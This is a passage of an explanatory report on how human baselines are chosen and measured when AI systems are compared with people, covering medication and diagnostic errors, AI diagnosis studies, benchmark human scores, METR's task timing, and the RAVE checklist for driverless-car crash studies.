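The definition of an error matters nearly as much as the method. In a companion study of 36 institutions, observers found errors in 605 of 3,216 doses, or 19%, according to *Personalised, predictive and preventive medication process in hospitals*. But 43% of those errors were doses given at the wrong time, and excluding them lowers the rate to about 11%. Physicians judged only 7% of the errors potentially harmful, which is about 1.3% of doses. Keers, Williams and Cooke (2013), in *Prevalence and nature of medication administration errors in health care settings*, likewise found that nearly one dose in five was wrong and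 that most of the errors concerned timing. A machine whose only advantage over nurses was punctuality would easily beat them on the overall error rate, but might not make fewer potentially harmful errors.

The unit of measurement can also double the error rate. *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry* counted one set of prescribing errors in four ways, and the rate per patient-day was twice the rate per ordered medication. A patient-day counts as wrong if any of that day's medicines is wrong, so patients who take many drugs raise the rate per patient-day.

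### Estimating how often doctors get the diagnosis wrong

A medication error is a departure from a written order. A diagnosis has no written order to check against, so researchers need a later or better opinion about what was wrong with the patient, which they get from chart review, autopsies and second readings. Each of these sources covers different patients.

In a chart review, doctors read patients' records and judge whether a colleague missed a chance to make the right diagnosis. Reading random charts turns up few errors, so researchers often start with patients who fared badly, such as those admitted to hospital soon after a clinic visit. *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) combined three studies and estimated that about 5% of US adults experience a diagnostic error each year. *Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Adults Who Died or Were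 Transferred to Intensive Care* (Auerbach and colleagues, 2024) found errors in 23% of 2,428 patients. These patients were much sicker than those in the first paper, so using 23% as a general human baseline would make doctors look far worse than they are.

Autopsies give a firmer answer about what the patient had, but doctors tend to request them when they are unsure of the diagnosis. *Changes in Rates of Autopsy-Detected Diagnostic Errors Over Time* (Shojania et al., 2003) estimates that a US hospital that autopsies 5% of patients who die would find a major missed diagnosis in 24.4% of those autopsies. If the hospital autopsied everyone who died, the figure would be 8.4%, so the selection of patients alone roughly triples the measured rate. Even a complete set of autopsies would leave out every misdiagnosed patient who survived.

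In radiology, a second doctor often rereads the same image. Siegle and colleagues (1998) found that reviewers at six community hospitals disagreed with 4.4% of interpretations. Abujudeh and colleagues (2010) had three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal CT scans without knowing what the first report said. They had major disagreements with a colleague's report in 26% of cases and with their own earlier report in 32%. Both the cases and the procedure probably contribute to the gap between the two studies. Abdominal CT scans are harder to read than most images, and a reviewer who can see the first report may be inclined to accept it.

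A disagreement isn't quite the same as an error. When two readings conflict, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Readers who agree may also have missed the same tumour.

Hindsight affects all of these methods, because a reviewer who knows that the patient died of a blood clot will see signs of a clot throughout the chart. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) measured a related bias in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*. They gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of cases in which a patient had come to harm. Some read that the harm was temporary and others that it was permanent, but the cases were otherwise identical. The share who called the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent. Reviews of bad outcomes therefore tend to exaggerate human error. If a separate team grades an AI system on the same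 cases without knowing the outcomes, the comparison favours the AI.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

If every method misses some errors, researchers can estimate the total from the overlap between the errors that two methods find. Ecologists use this technique, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and Flannagan and colleagues used it for ride-hail crashes in San Francisco.

Suppose observers find 60 errors, chart reviewers find 50, and 30 errors are on both lists. The chart reviewers caught half of the observers' errors, so their own 50 are probably about half of the total:

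**estimated total = errors on list A × errors on list B ÷ errors on both lists = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100**

The two lists contain 80 different errors between them, which leaves about 20 that neither method found. Allowing only for chance, the 95% range for the total number of errors is about 84 to 115.

The calculation assumes that an error on one list is no more likely than any other error to be on the second. This is often false because some errors are obvious to everybody. A tenfold overdose that makes a patient collapse will appear in both the observer's notes and the chart, while a slightly late antibiotic may appear in neither.

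Suppose a ward has 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones. Each method catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones:

| | Real errors | On list A | On list B | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 | 100 |
| Subtle | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| All together | 200 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 122 |

The combined lists overlap a lot because both contain mostly obvious errors. Each method therefore seems to catch 82% of all errors when it catches only half, and the estimated total is 122 errors instead of 200. This makes people look more accurate than they are. Estimating obvious and subtle errors separately gives the right total, but the estimate for subtle errors then depends on a single error that both methods found. If both had found two of the same subtle errors, the estimate would fall from 100 to 50.

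The estimate can also be too high. If observers mostly notice wrong doses and chart reviewers mostly notice bad prescriptions, the lists will hardly overlap even if each is nearly complete for its own kind of error. Kaboli, Glasgow and colleagues (2010), in *Identifying medication misadventures*, used four sources for the same 126 patients, including doctors, nurses and the patients, and found poor agreement. That could mean that many errors went undetected, or that patients and doctors notice different things.

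### Microsoft's diagnostic test

The best-known comparison of AI with doctors avoids most of these problems by using cases with a published answer. In the Microsoft study *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model that has the full case file supplies the results. A second model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment.

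The human baseline came from 21 American and British doctors with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked on the 56 most recent cases, and each completed about 36 of them. Their diagnoses were correct 19.9% of the time, and the best doctor reached 41%. Microsoft's system has one AI model play five doctors who debate the case. It got 80% to 85.5% of the 304 cases right, depending on its settings.

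Microsoft had barred the doctors from using outside resources, including search engines, textbooks, colleagues and AI models, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out. They were also all generalists, working on cases that a generalist would normally refer to a specialist.

Nori and colleagues reply that the journal's cases are online, so a doctor with a search engine could have found the answer, and that some search engines now add AI-written summaries. They wanted to measure what doctors know, not how well doctors use AI. These are good reasons to ban searching but much weaker reasons to ban textbooks, since a textbook can't contain the answer to a case published after it. They also concede that their figure for doctors is only a rough approximation, and ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital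 team.

A later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, gives some idea of how much the ban on reference materials mattered. Doctors who could consult them got 36.1% of the journal cases right, compared with 83.2% for the AI system, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). On 325 emergency department records, doctors scored 46.8% and the system 80.3%. The rise from 19.9% to 36.1% on the journal cases may partly reflect different doctors or cases. The critics were probably right that the first baseline was too low, but doctors with reference materials still scored far below the system. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that these doctors weren't specialists working together, and the study doesn't show how such a team would have done.

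Microsoft also asked the doctors in the 2025 study to complete as many cases as possible. They had no time limit but spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. Doctors treating such a patient might return to the problem for days, so testing them this way makes them look worse than they are at work.

The possibility that the AI won by ordering more tests is a less serious objection. At its highest score, the system spent $7,184 per case on tests and visits, while the doctors spent $2,963. But with a tighter budget, it spent about $2,400 and still got 79.9% of cases right.

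The choice of patients is a more serious limitation. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so they couldn't measure false alarms. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic have a serious disease. An AI system catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 990, while a doctor catches 6 and wrongly flags 1%. The system finds three more sick patients but raises 99 false alarms, compared with about 10 for the doctor. If the test included only sick patients, the system would score 90% and the doctor 60%, and the false alarms wouldn't show up in the results.

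### Clinicians at work

The strongest comparison from 2026 under normal working conditions took place at a primary care clinic in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had patients describe their symptoms by text to Google's AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot, up to five days before an urgent appointment. Of the 100 patients who finished a chat, 98 saw a clinician as planned. Eight weeks later, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's output read each patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis.

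A separate panel rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of AMIE and the clinicians. AMIE tended to list more possible diagnoses, so the researchers cut the two lists for each patient to the same length. They also used an AI model to rewrite all the plans in one format, and checked 270 of the rewritten texts for changes in meaning. Then they asked the raters to guess who had written what. The raters were right 59% of the time (95% interval 49% to 69%), so these changes hid the source fairly well.

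The raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of their plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. With only 98 patients, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%.

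This result is much less dramatic than Microsoft's, partly because the patients had everyday complaints and the clinicians had their usual resources. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read the medical history, and AMIE could do neither. But the researchers took the clinicians' diagnoses from their notes, which favours AMIE because a busy doctor doesn't write down every possibility.

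The clinicians also received AMIE's transcript and its list of possible diagnoses before the appointment. Some didn't read the transcript, including 16 of the 60 who returned a survey, but the others had AI help, so their performance isn't a baseline for clinicians working alone. The transcript may also have affected AMIE's accuracy score. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, which often rested on the clinician's judgement. If AMIE's list influenced that judgement, AMIE got credit for an answer it had suggested.

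In an earlier study, Adam Rodman and colleagues instead gave OpenAI's o1-preview model and two doctors the same information, the written records of 76 emergency patients at three stages of care, as Smithsonian magazine reports. At the first stage, the model named the right diagnosis or something very close to it for 67% of patients, and the doctors did so for 55% and 50%, according to Hoodline (2026). The scorers didn't know which answers came from the model. The model's lead shrank as the records grew longer. An emergency doctor would normally see the patient as well, so a test on written records alone favours the model.

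The model's lead over the better doctor was about nine patients, and a different pair of doctors might have matched the model. If doctors' individual accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average of two doctors is uncertain by about 14 points either way, however many cases they read. With 21 doctors, the uncertainty falls to about 4 points. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) used eight doctors, three of them second-year residents, in a single six-hour session in Warsaw.

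Clinicians' experience matters as well as their number. LaGrego (2026) reports in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that an AI model beat less experienced clinicians but not expert dermatologists. By recruiting only one of these groups, the researchers could have supported either the claim that AI outperforms clinicians or the claim that clinicians outperform AI.

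### What a fair clinical baseline requires

Doctors and the AI system should diagnose the same cases, preferably every patient who comes to a clinic over some period, including those with nothing seriously wrong. Researchers can then count false alarms as well as missed diagnoses.

The doctor and the AI system should also have the same information. The simplest way is to freeze each patient's record at a set moment, such as the end of triage, and give both that version. But a company that wants its system to replace the appointment is making a broader claim. In that case, the doctor should examine the patient, the system should work with whatever it can find out for itself, and any difference in what they learn is part of the result.

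Doctors should have their usual tools, including reference works, colleagues and the option of a referral. Microsoft worried that doctors might look up the answers online, but nobody can do that if the cases come from recent hospital records. If the doctors normally use an AI model, researchers should test them both with and without it. The scores without it show how the AI system being tested compares with unaided people, and the scores with it show what a hospital would gain by switching to that system.

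The people who judge the answers shouldn't know whether a clinician or the AI system wrote each one. Removing names isn't enough if the AI system writes longer lists or neater sentences, so the answers need a common format. Researchers can check whether this hides the source by asking the judges to guess it. Whoever decides on the correct diagnosis should not see either answer beforehand, and should follow up every patient. If researchers check only those who return to the hospital, they will miss people who were misdiagnosed and went elsewhere. Judges who rate a treatment plan shouldn't know how the patient fared, or they may mark down a sensible plan because the patient was unlucky.

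## Human scores in tests of AI models

Most comparisons between people and AI models use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers test every model in much the same way but often say little about how they tested people.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the papers behind 101 benchmarks for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. Of these papers, 52 gave no human baseline, and 28 gave a human score but not the number of people tested. Only one mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

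### Four ways to show people a picture

Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter. They took 96 questions from each of ten benchmarks and cut each question to two possible answers, so that guessing would score about 50%. In half of the trials, people saw the picture for 80 milliseconds, which is long enough to get the gist of a scene but usually too short for them to move their eyes. In the other half, they looked for as long as they liked. Some people read the question before seeing the picture, and others read it only afterwards.

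Each person answered 240 questions, a quarter of them under each condition. Different people saw the same question under different conditions, so neither harder questions nor weaker participants can explain the gaps between the scores:

| Condition | Picture shown for | Question first? | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 milliseconds | No | 66.9% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 milliseconds | Yes | 68.7% |
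| Free viewing | As long as people liked | No | 75.8% |
| Guided search | As long as people liked | Yes | 81.0% |

These scores come from 100 people who took part online. The study had 153 participants, including 20 who took part in person and 33 who answered some of the questions with their original two to five options.

Of the 20 AI models that took the same test, 13 beat the people who only glimpsed the picture, but only 6 beat the people who did a guided search, knowing the question and taking their time. Whether the seven models in between outperform people depends on the conditions under which people were tested, which almost no benchmark paper reports. A glimpse understates how well people can do the task. Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard baseline because it comes closest to how researchers test models.

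Three of the ten benchmarks already had a single published human score, and only one of these scores is close to the new measurement:

| Benchmark | Published human score | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 89.5% | 87.5% |
| MMVP | 95.7% | 82.5% |
| V* | 99.0% | 60.6% |

The comparison is rough, because the published scores cover every question in its original format. For MMVP, the real gap is probably larger than it looks, because the published score counts a pair of questions as correct only if both answers are right. If people's errors are independent, 82.5% on single questions corresponds to about 68% on pairs.

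V* asks about small details in large pictures. The participants saw each picture at a fixed size, at most 6.7 inches wide, and couldn't zoom in, so they may not have been able to see some of the details. They scored only about ten points better than guessing. The published score of 99% may be closer to what people can do when they can inspect the whole picture, in which case the guided search score greatly understates human ability. V* and two similar benchmarks supplied 30% of all the questions, but 76% of those that the stronger models got right and most people got wrong. For such questions, Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom or labelling the human score as limited by the display.

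The number of answer options matters about as much as the viewing condition. On 192 questions, people in the guided search condition got 73.6% right with two options and 57.8% with the original options. A model that scored 65% with the original options would do better than people who had the same options, but would look worse if compared with people who had only two.

### How METR measures human working time

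Some professional tasks take minutes and others take days, so a percentage of correct answers is not very informative. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, therefore measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds about half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

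*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes how METR gets the human times for its current set of 228 tasks, most of which involve software. METR recruits professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and typically times about four attempts at each task. A program checks whether each attempt succeeded. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For the 29% of tasks where too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

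METR pays bonuses for speed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that people succeeded in 61% of their attempts at tasks from HCAST, the collection that supplies most of the tasks. Only 110 of 189 tasks had at least one success.

METR leaves the failed attempts out of the human time. Suppose five programmers try the same task. Three finish, after 2, 3 and 4.5 hours, and the other two give up after 6 and 8 hours:

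| Treatment of the two failed attempts | Human time for the task |
|---|---|
| Leave them out, as METR does | 3.0 hours |
| Pretend that both finished when they gave up | 4.2 hours |
| Assume that they would have finished after 12 and 16 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Take the median of all five | 4.5 hours |

The median doesn't require guessing how long the two would have needed, because they had already worked for more than 4.5 hours. It can't be calculated once half or more of the people fail.

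Leaving out failures makes people look faster than they are. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks like this one, METR gives it a horizon of 3 hours, although a typical programmer needs 4.5. The speed bonuses probably shorten the human times too. But METR's participants know their field and haven't seen the task before. An employee who works on the same software every day might be much quicker, so the human times may be too long for judging whether a model could replace that employee, which would make the model look more capable than it is.

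### Criticism of the human times

In a January note, METR (2026) defends leaving out the failures, arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to how long the task takes. It acknowledges that survival analysis would give longer times. This method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, would treat someone who gave up after six hours as needing more than six hours for the task. METR also says that an ordinary average of the successful times would be about 25% higher than the geometric mean.

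METR's reason is sound for some failures. If somebody solves the problem in two hours but saves the answer in the wrong place, we learn little from the failure about the time needed. But METR's researchers have also said that participants often realised a task would take too long, gave up, and moved on to other tasks to earn speed bonuses. Those failures are evidence about time, because people gave up on the tasks they expected to be slow.

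A programmer who contributed a task to HCAST makes a related criticism in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. Participants could drop tasks if they weren't making progress, and METR in effect stopped most attempts at eight hours. If a typical person needs ten hours for a task, only unusually fast people finish in time, and their average time is below eight hours. The programmer revised the post substantially after METR's researchers replied, but kept this point.

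The longest tasks have the fewest measured human times. When METR (2026) released the current set of tasks, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the rest were estimates. A month later, METR (2026) reported that models had nearly saturated even this set, so METR needs still longer tasks. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* mentions the option of having AI models estimate how long a task would take people. That would be much cheaper than timing people, but somebody would have to check the estimates against real human times, and few exist for long tasks.

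The bias matters more for a single model's horizon than for the trend. If every human time is a third too short, every model's horizon is also a third too short, but the doubling time stays the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* likewise finds a shift towards shorter task lengths but no clear effect on their spread. However, people probably fail more often at long tasks. If so, leaving out failures shortens the measured times for long tasks most, and horizons are growing faster than METR's figures suggest.

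In March, METR (2026) considered more flexible statistical models, including some that let a task's difficulty for an AI model differ from the time people need. It was unsure how these would affect the results but thought the results would probably stay within the existing confidence intervals. That is only mildly reassuring, because the intervals are very wide. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit was 2.3 times the estimate.

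METR also counts a model's failures in its success rate but drops people's failures from the data. If 40% of people succeed at eight-hour tasks and a model succeeds at 45%, the model's horizon is less than eight hours, even though it finishes such tasks more often than people do.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes comparing models with people's measured success rate at each task length, instead of a fixed 50%. METR gives little weight to those rates because its participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. It was trying to time successful runs, not measure how often people succeed. The post responds that imperfect human data are still a better guide than a fixed target that no human group has to meet.

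Both sides have a point, but their methods are biased in opposite directions. A fixed 50% success threshold can favour people by holding models to a standard that people don't reach. A success rate from participants who could earn more by quitting would be too low, which would favour models. METR could narrow the gap between the two methods' results by paying a new group only for finished tasks, with no bonus for speed.

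### Average people or the best experts

Researchers also have to decide how to turn several people's results into one human score. Suppose five people score 20, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a test, and a model averages 75 over several runs:

| Human baseline | Score | Does the model beat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 64 | Yes |
| Median | 70 | Yes |
| Best of two people, averaged over all possible pairs | 80 | No |
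| Best of all five | 90 | No |

The mean is lower than the median because one person did very badly. That person may have misunderstood the instructions, in which case the mean understates how well people do. But if a fifth of the people who do the job are that bad at it, the mean better represents the performance a machine would replace.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses only the best human attempt at each task as its baseline. The benchmark measures how well a model plans AI research, using eight tasks such as training a language model with limited computing time. The person or model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes the code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. Both this preparation and the use of the best attempt make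 the baseline stronger.

Jaffe and Sherburn averaged six runs per task for each model. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. For example, it would take about 17 hours of computing time to reach a score that took the best expert 40 hours. The comparison favours the experts because it sets an average run against the best human attempt, so the model's lead over a typical expert is probably larger.

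Giving people and the model the same number of tries can reverse a result. In the invented example, the model's average of 75 is below the 80 for the best of two people. But if the model scores 65, 75 and 85 in three runs, the best of two runs averages about 82, which is above 80. A best score is also partly luck, so the person who comes first on one test often does a little worse on the next.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes testing ordinary people instead. The sample would be large, demographically representative and limited to adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They would get the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools as the model. The result would be the percentage of people the model outperforms, reported separately for ten abilities such as memory and reasoning. In the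 invented example, the model outperforms three people out of five, or 60%.

Readers learn more from this than from a single average because they can see whether a model outscores half of the people or nearly all of them. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a model to beat the best person in the sample, but point out that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. A random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of missing the top 1% of the population entirely, so its best score could easily be too low to represent the population's top performers.

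The education requirement raises the human baseline above that of all adults. Burnell and colleagues justify it by saying that real-world tasks often need knowledge from formal education. Romero and colleagues would rather use the whole population of the world. Nobody has tested such a sample, so they start from existing tests, including international school tests, and ask a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done. The best versions of this method had small errors when checked on groups with known results, but much of the human score is still an AI model's estimate.

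Neither population would suit *TasteVal*. Most adults have never trained a language model, so a representative sample would score close to zero, and a mediocre model would look superhuman.

### Questions chosen because a model failed

A comparison can be unfair even if the researchers choose the right people, because the questions may favour one side. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for easy questions that AI models still get wrong, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries.

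Four people then answered each of the 315 remaining questions, and Kelly and colleagues kept those that at least three people got right. They also removed questions that were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer. This left 136 questions, and three variants of each brought the total to 544.

Both the model filter and the human filter favour people. Suppose a model and a person each get 900 out of 1,000 questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made up of the 100 questions the model got wrong, the model's original answers would score 0% and the person's about 90%, although the two are equally good. On a second try, the model would also get about 90% if its mistakes were random slips, but would fail again if it lacked the skill to answer those questions. Real mistakes are a mixture of both, so a model that helped to select the questions will usually score too low on them,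 but not zero.

The human filter, by contrast, raises people's scores. On all 315 questions, people were right 80.3% of the time. Counting only their answers to the 251 questions that passed the filter, they were right 90.8% of the time, and the figure is the same for the final 136. Part of this increase is real, since the filter removed hard questions, but part is luck. If all 315 questions had been equally hard, the filter would still have raised the score from 80.3% to about 88%. New participants would therefore probably score below 90.8% on the final questions, and testing some would be an easy way to find out how far below.

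Although both filters favoured people, the best models still did better. On a single try, 12 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested scored above 90.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 97.8%. One reason is that 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions, so the filter had selected questions that older models got wrong. People answered only the 136 original questions, but the variants were about equally hard for models.

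The model filter also changes the mix of subjects. Among the 315 candidates, people did best on questions about pictures, with 84% right, and worst on mathematical and rule-following ones, with 76%. The order was reversed for models, which did worst on pictures. Choosing questions that models get wrong therefore tends to favor the kinds that people find easiest. In the final version, 58% of the questions include an image. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they chose questions to expose weaknesses and that the test isn't a sample of what people ask every day. Its results can show that models still make certain mistakes, but not that people make fewer in general.

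### Number of tries

*Humanity's First Exam* mainly tests reliability. Its strictest score is the chance that a model answers four related questions correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 92.4% on this measure, and the top five models average 85.8%.

Each person answered a question only once, so comparing these figures with the human 90.8% doesn't show that people are more reliable than most of the top models. Someone with a 90.8% chance of being right each time would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time, if their mistakes were independent.

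People would probably do better than 21%, because their mistakes tend to cluster on particular questions, as models' mistakes do. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were unrelated, its 97.8% on single tries would mean getting all 16 tries right about 70% of the time, but it did so 92.4% of the time. Nobody has tested people on 16 tries, so their reliability on this measure is unknown.

METR has a similar difficulty with reliability. It doesn't publish the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, partly because estimating it would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and reliable human times are harder to get for those.

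The right number of attempts also depends on their cost. In *TasteVal*, an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary and computing time, and an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. Six attempts by the model cost less than a fifth of one by an expert. A manager who wants the best result for a fixed budget should therefore compare one attempt by an expert with many by the model, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model has better judgement should give both the same number of attempts.

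### AI help for the people in the baseline

Researchers who test people now have to decide whether to let them use AI, much as Microsoft had to decide whether doctors could use reference books. Kelly and colleagues banned AI models, search engines, calculators, and copying and pasting. The models had no tools either, so the conditions were similar. Still, a simple tool would have prevented many of the human slips. On one question, three out of four people left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

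Jaffe and Sherburn banned AI help with designing experiments and interpreting the results. The ban suits their aim of comparing the model's judgement with an expert's, but it makes people look worse than they are at work, where many researchers now use AI.

The experts still had to work through an AI coding agent, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Another AI model checked each proposal before the agent saw it, and rejected about 5.6 proposals per attempt from the best experts, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Most of the rejected human proposals were too vague. The experts improved with practice, and their rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing time than in the first ten. Rejections didn't use computing time, so they may not have changed the result much, but writing instructions for an AI agent is a separate skill from research judgement.

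Researchers who ban AI help also have to enforce the ban. Suppose people score 80% on their own and a chatbot scores 95%. If a fifth of the participants secretly copy the chatbot's answers, the human baseline rises to 83%, which overstates how well people do on their own. Copying is harder to prevent when participants work from home. Researchers can record participants' screens, or test a smaller group in person as a check.

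### Uncertainty from a handful of people

With 100 online participants, Kang and colleagues estimated the guided search score fairly precisely (95% interval 79.4% to 82.5%). The score varied by 14 points depending on the viewing condition, so describing the conditions would have helped much more than recruiting more people.

METR has far fewer people per task. Suppose three people finish a task in a geometric mean of 3 hours, and about two-thirds of all programmers would take between half and twice the typical time. The 95% interval for the typical time then runs from about 1.4 to 6.6 hours. Over 228 tasks, such errors partly cancel out because some times are too long and others too short, but the errors from leaving out failures don't cancel because they all shorten the human times.

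*TasteVal* has an average of three experts per task, and its intervals don't account for how the results might have differed with other experts. Jaffe and Sherburn give a range of 1.15 to 4.37 for Opus 5.5's advantage of 2.3, which they calculated by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the model's runs while keeping the human results fixed. The lower end is only slightly above 1, which would mean no advantage, so including the uncertainty about the experts could widen the range enough to include a tie.

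The invented scores illustrate how much the choice of experts can matter. The better score in a pair averages 80, but in 3 of the 10 possible pairs neither person scores above 70, so the model would win with 75. With three people, the best score averages 85, so a task with three experts has a higher human baseline than a task with two, even if the experts are equally good.

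## What the cases share and a standard drawn from them

Choosing stronger experts raises the human score in a test of AI models, much as choosing a more dangerous city raises the human crash rate in a comparison with robotaxis. The eight cases involve very different work, but all of them depend on how researchers looked for errors, which errors they missed and whose work they examined:

| Case | How researchers found errors | What they missed | People in the baseline | Side that the remaining bias favours |
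|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver surveys | Asked drivers | Forgotten and unnoticed events | Drivers who chose to answer | People |
| Filmed driving | Sensor triggers, then analysts | Danger that set off no trigger | Volunteers, up to 2013 | Either, depending on the triggers and on driving style |
| Waymo's comparison | Police records plus an estimate of unreported crashes | Some unreported serious crashes | All drivers, weighted by Waymo's routes | Probably people |
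| Insurance institute's recount | Coders chose the robotaxi crashes that a person would report | Human crashes that police never recorded | All drivers in four urban areas | People in San Francisco, unclear elsewhere |
| Tesla's figures | Cars sent in crash data | FSD's part in crashes more than five seconds after a takeover | Tesla owners and the average US driver | Probably the machine |
| Choice of drivers | Fleet data, insurance claims, simulations | Miles that people drive drunk or tired | Ride-hail drivers, drivers of recent cars, ideal drivers | Depends on the claim |
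| Doctors and nurses | Incident reports, charts, observers, staged cases | 456 of 457 medication errors, in incident reports | Nurses at work, doctors without textbooks | People in incident reports, the machine in Microsoft's first test |
| Tests of AI models | Answer keys and timed tasks | Failed attempts, in METR's human times | Online participants and paid experts | Either |

Errors missing from the data mostly favour people, because a person's mistake is less likely to leave a record. The largest biases in the machine's favour come from unequal conditions, such as comparing a machine's freeway miles with people's city miles. Correcting only one of these problems can make a comparison worse. If a hospital replaces incident reports with observers but gives its robot only the simple prescriptions, it removes a bias in favour of the nurses and keeps one in favour of the robot.

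### Records of real work and staged tests

Records and staged tests have nearly opposite weaknesses. Records cover real work but miss many errors. In a staged test, researchers know the right answers, so they catch almost every error, but they also set the conditions people work under. In HumanVQA, people's scores ranged from 67% to 81% depending on how long they saw a picture and whether they knew the question first.

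Staged tests can also cover situations that are too rare to study in records. Waymo could simulate 72 fatal crashes in Arizona without waiting for its cars to encounter them on the road. But a test can't measure how often such situations arise. Suppose people crash in 4% of cases where another car cuts in, and a machine crashes in 2%. If other drivers cut in front of the machine twice as often, perhaps because it leaves larger gaps, the two will have the same number of these crashes per mile.

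Some studies combine the strengths of both by searching real work for errors. Researchers filmed volunteers on ordinary trips, followed nurses on their rounds, and had doctors review the diagnoses of a Boston clinic's patients eight weeks later. These studies cost more than reading a database, and people may behave differently when they know they are being observed. Still, such studies are usually the best model for a human baseline, because the work is real and the researchers don't rely on anyone to report a mistake.

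### The RAVE checklist for driving studies

*RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published standard. It covers studies that compare the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers, and RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. Its 15 authors came from a working group that met in Washington, DC, in January 2024. Seven worked for companies developing automated vehicles (four for Waymo, two for Cruise and one for Torc Robotics). The others worked for insurers, universities and research institutes, including the insurance institute that later recounted Waymo's crashes.

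The checklist's 15 recommendations contain 43 items, of which Scanlon and colleagues mark 28 as required and 15 as recommended. Researchers must deal with differences in crash reporting, use the same units for people and machines, and discuss how their choices could bias the result. Matching exposure and repeating the calculation under different assumptions are only recommended.

Not requiring a correction for exposure seems too lenient. Goodall's correction for road type cut Autopilot's apparent advantage from 43% to 10%. Researchers often lack the data for such a correction, but the required items already apply only where the data allow, so this one could have been required too.

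The second item matters because a single assumption can greatly change a crash count. Scanlon and colleagues point to the study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, in which about 48% of Waymo's crashes changed a vehicle's speed by less than an estimated 1 mph. Including these contacts nearly doubles the total.

When some bias remains, the checklist's advice is to test how much it matters or to underestimate the machine's safety. Underestimating is sensible for a regulator deciding whether to allow a service, but it gives a poor estimate of the harm a machine prevents. Cautious choices also compound. If a machine crashes half as often as people, three choices that each raise its estimated relative crash rate by 20% shrink the apparent reduction from 50% to 14%.

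Scanlon and colleagues also recommend reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, which Tesla uses. Suppose one machine drives 1 million miles per crash, compared with 750,000 for people, and another drives 500,000, compared with 250,000 for people. Both machines go 250,000 miles further between crashes, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than people and the second has 50% fewer.

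The checklist leaves out near misses. It is meant for cars without a human supervisor, so it doesn't cover Tesla owners taking over from FSD. It requires a specific research question but doesn't specify which drivers belong in the baseline or require researchers to publish the baseline in advance.

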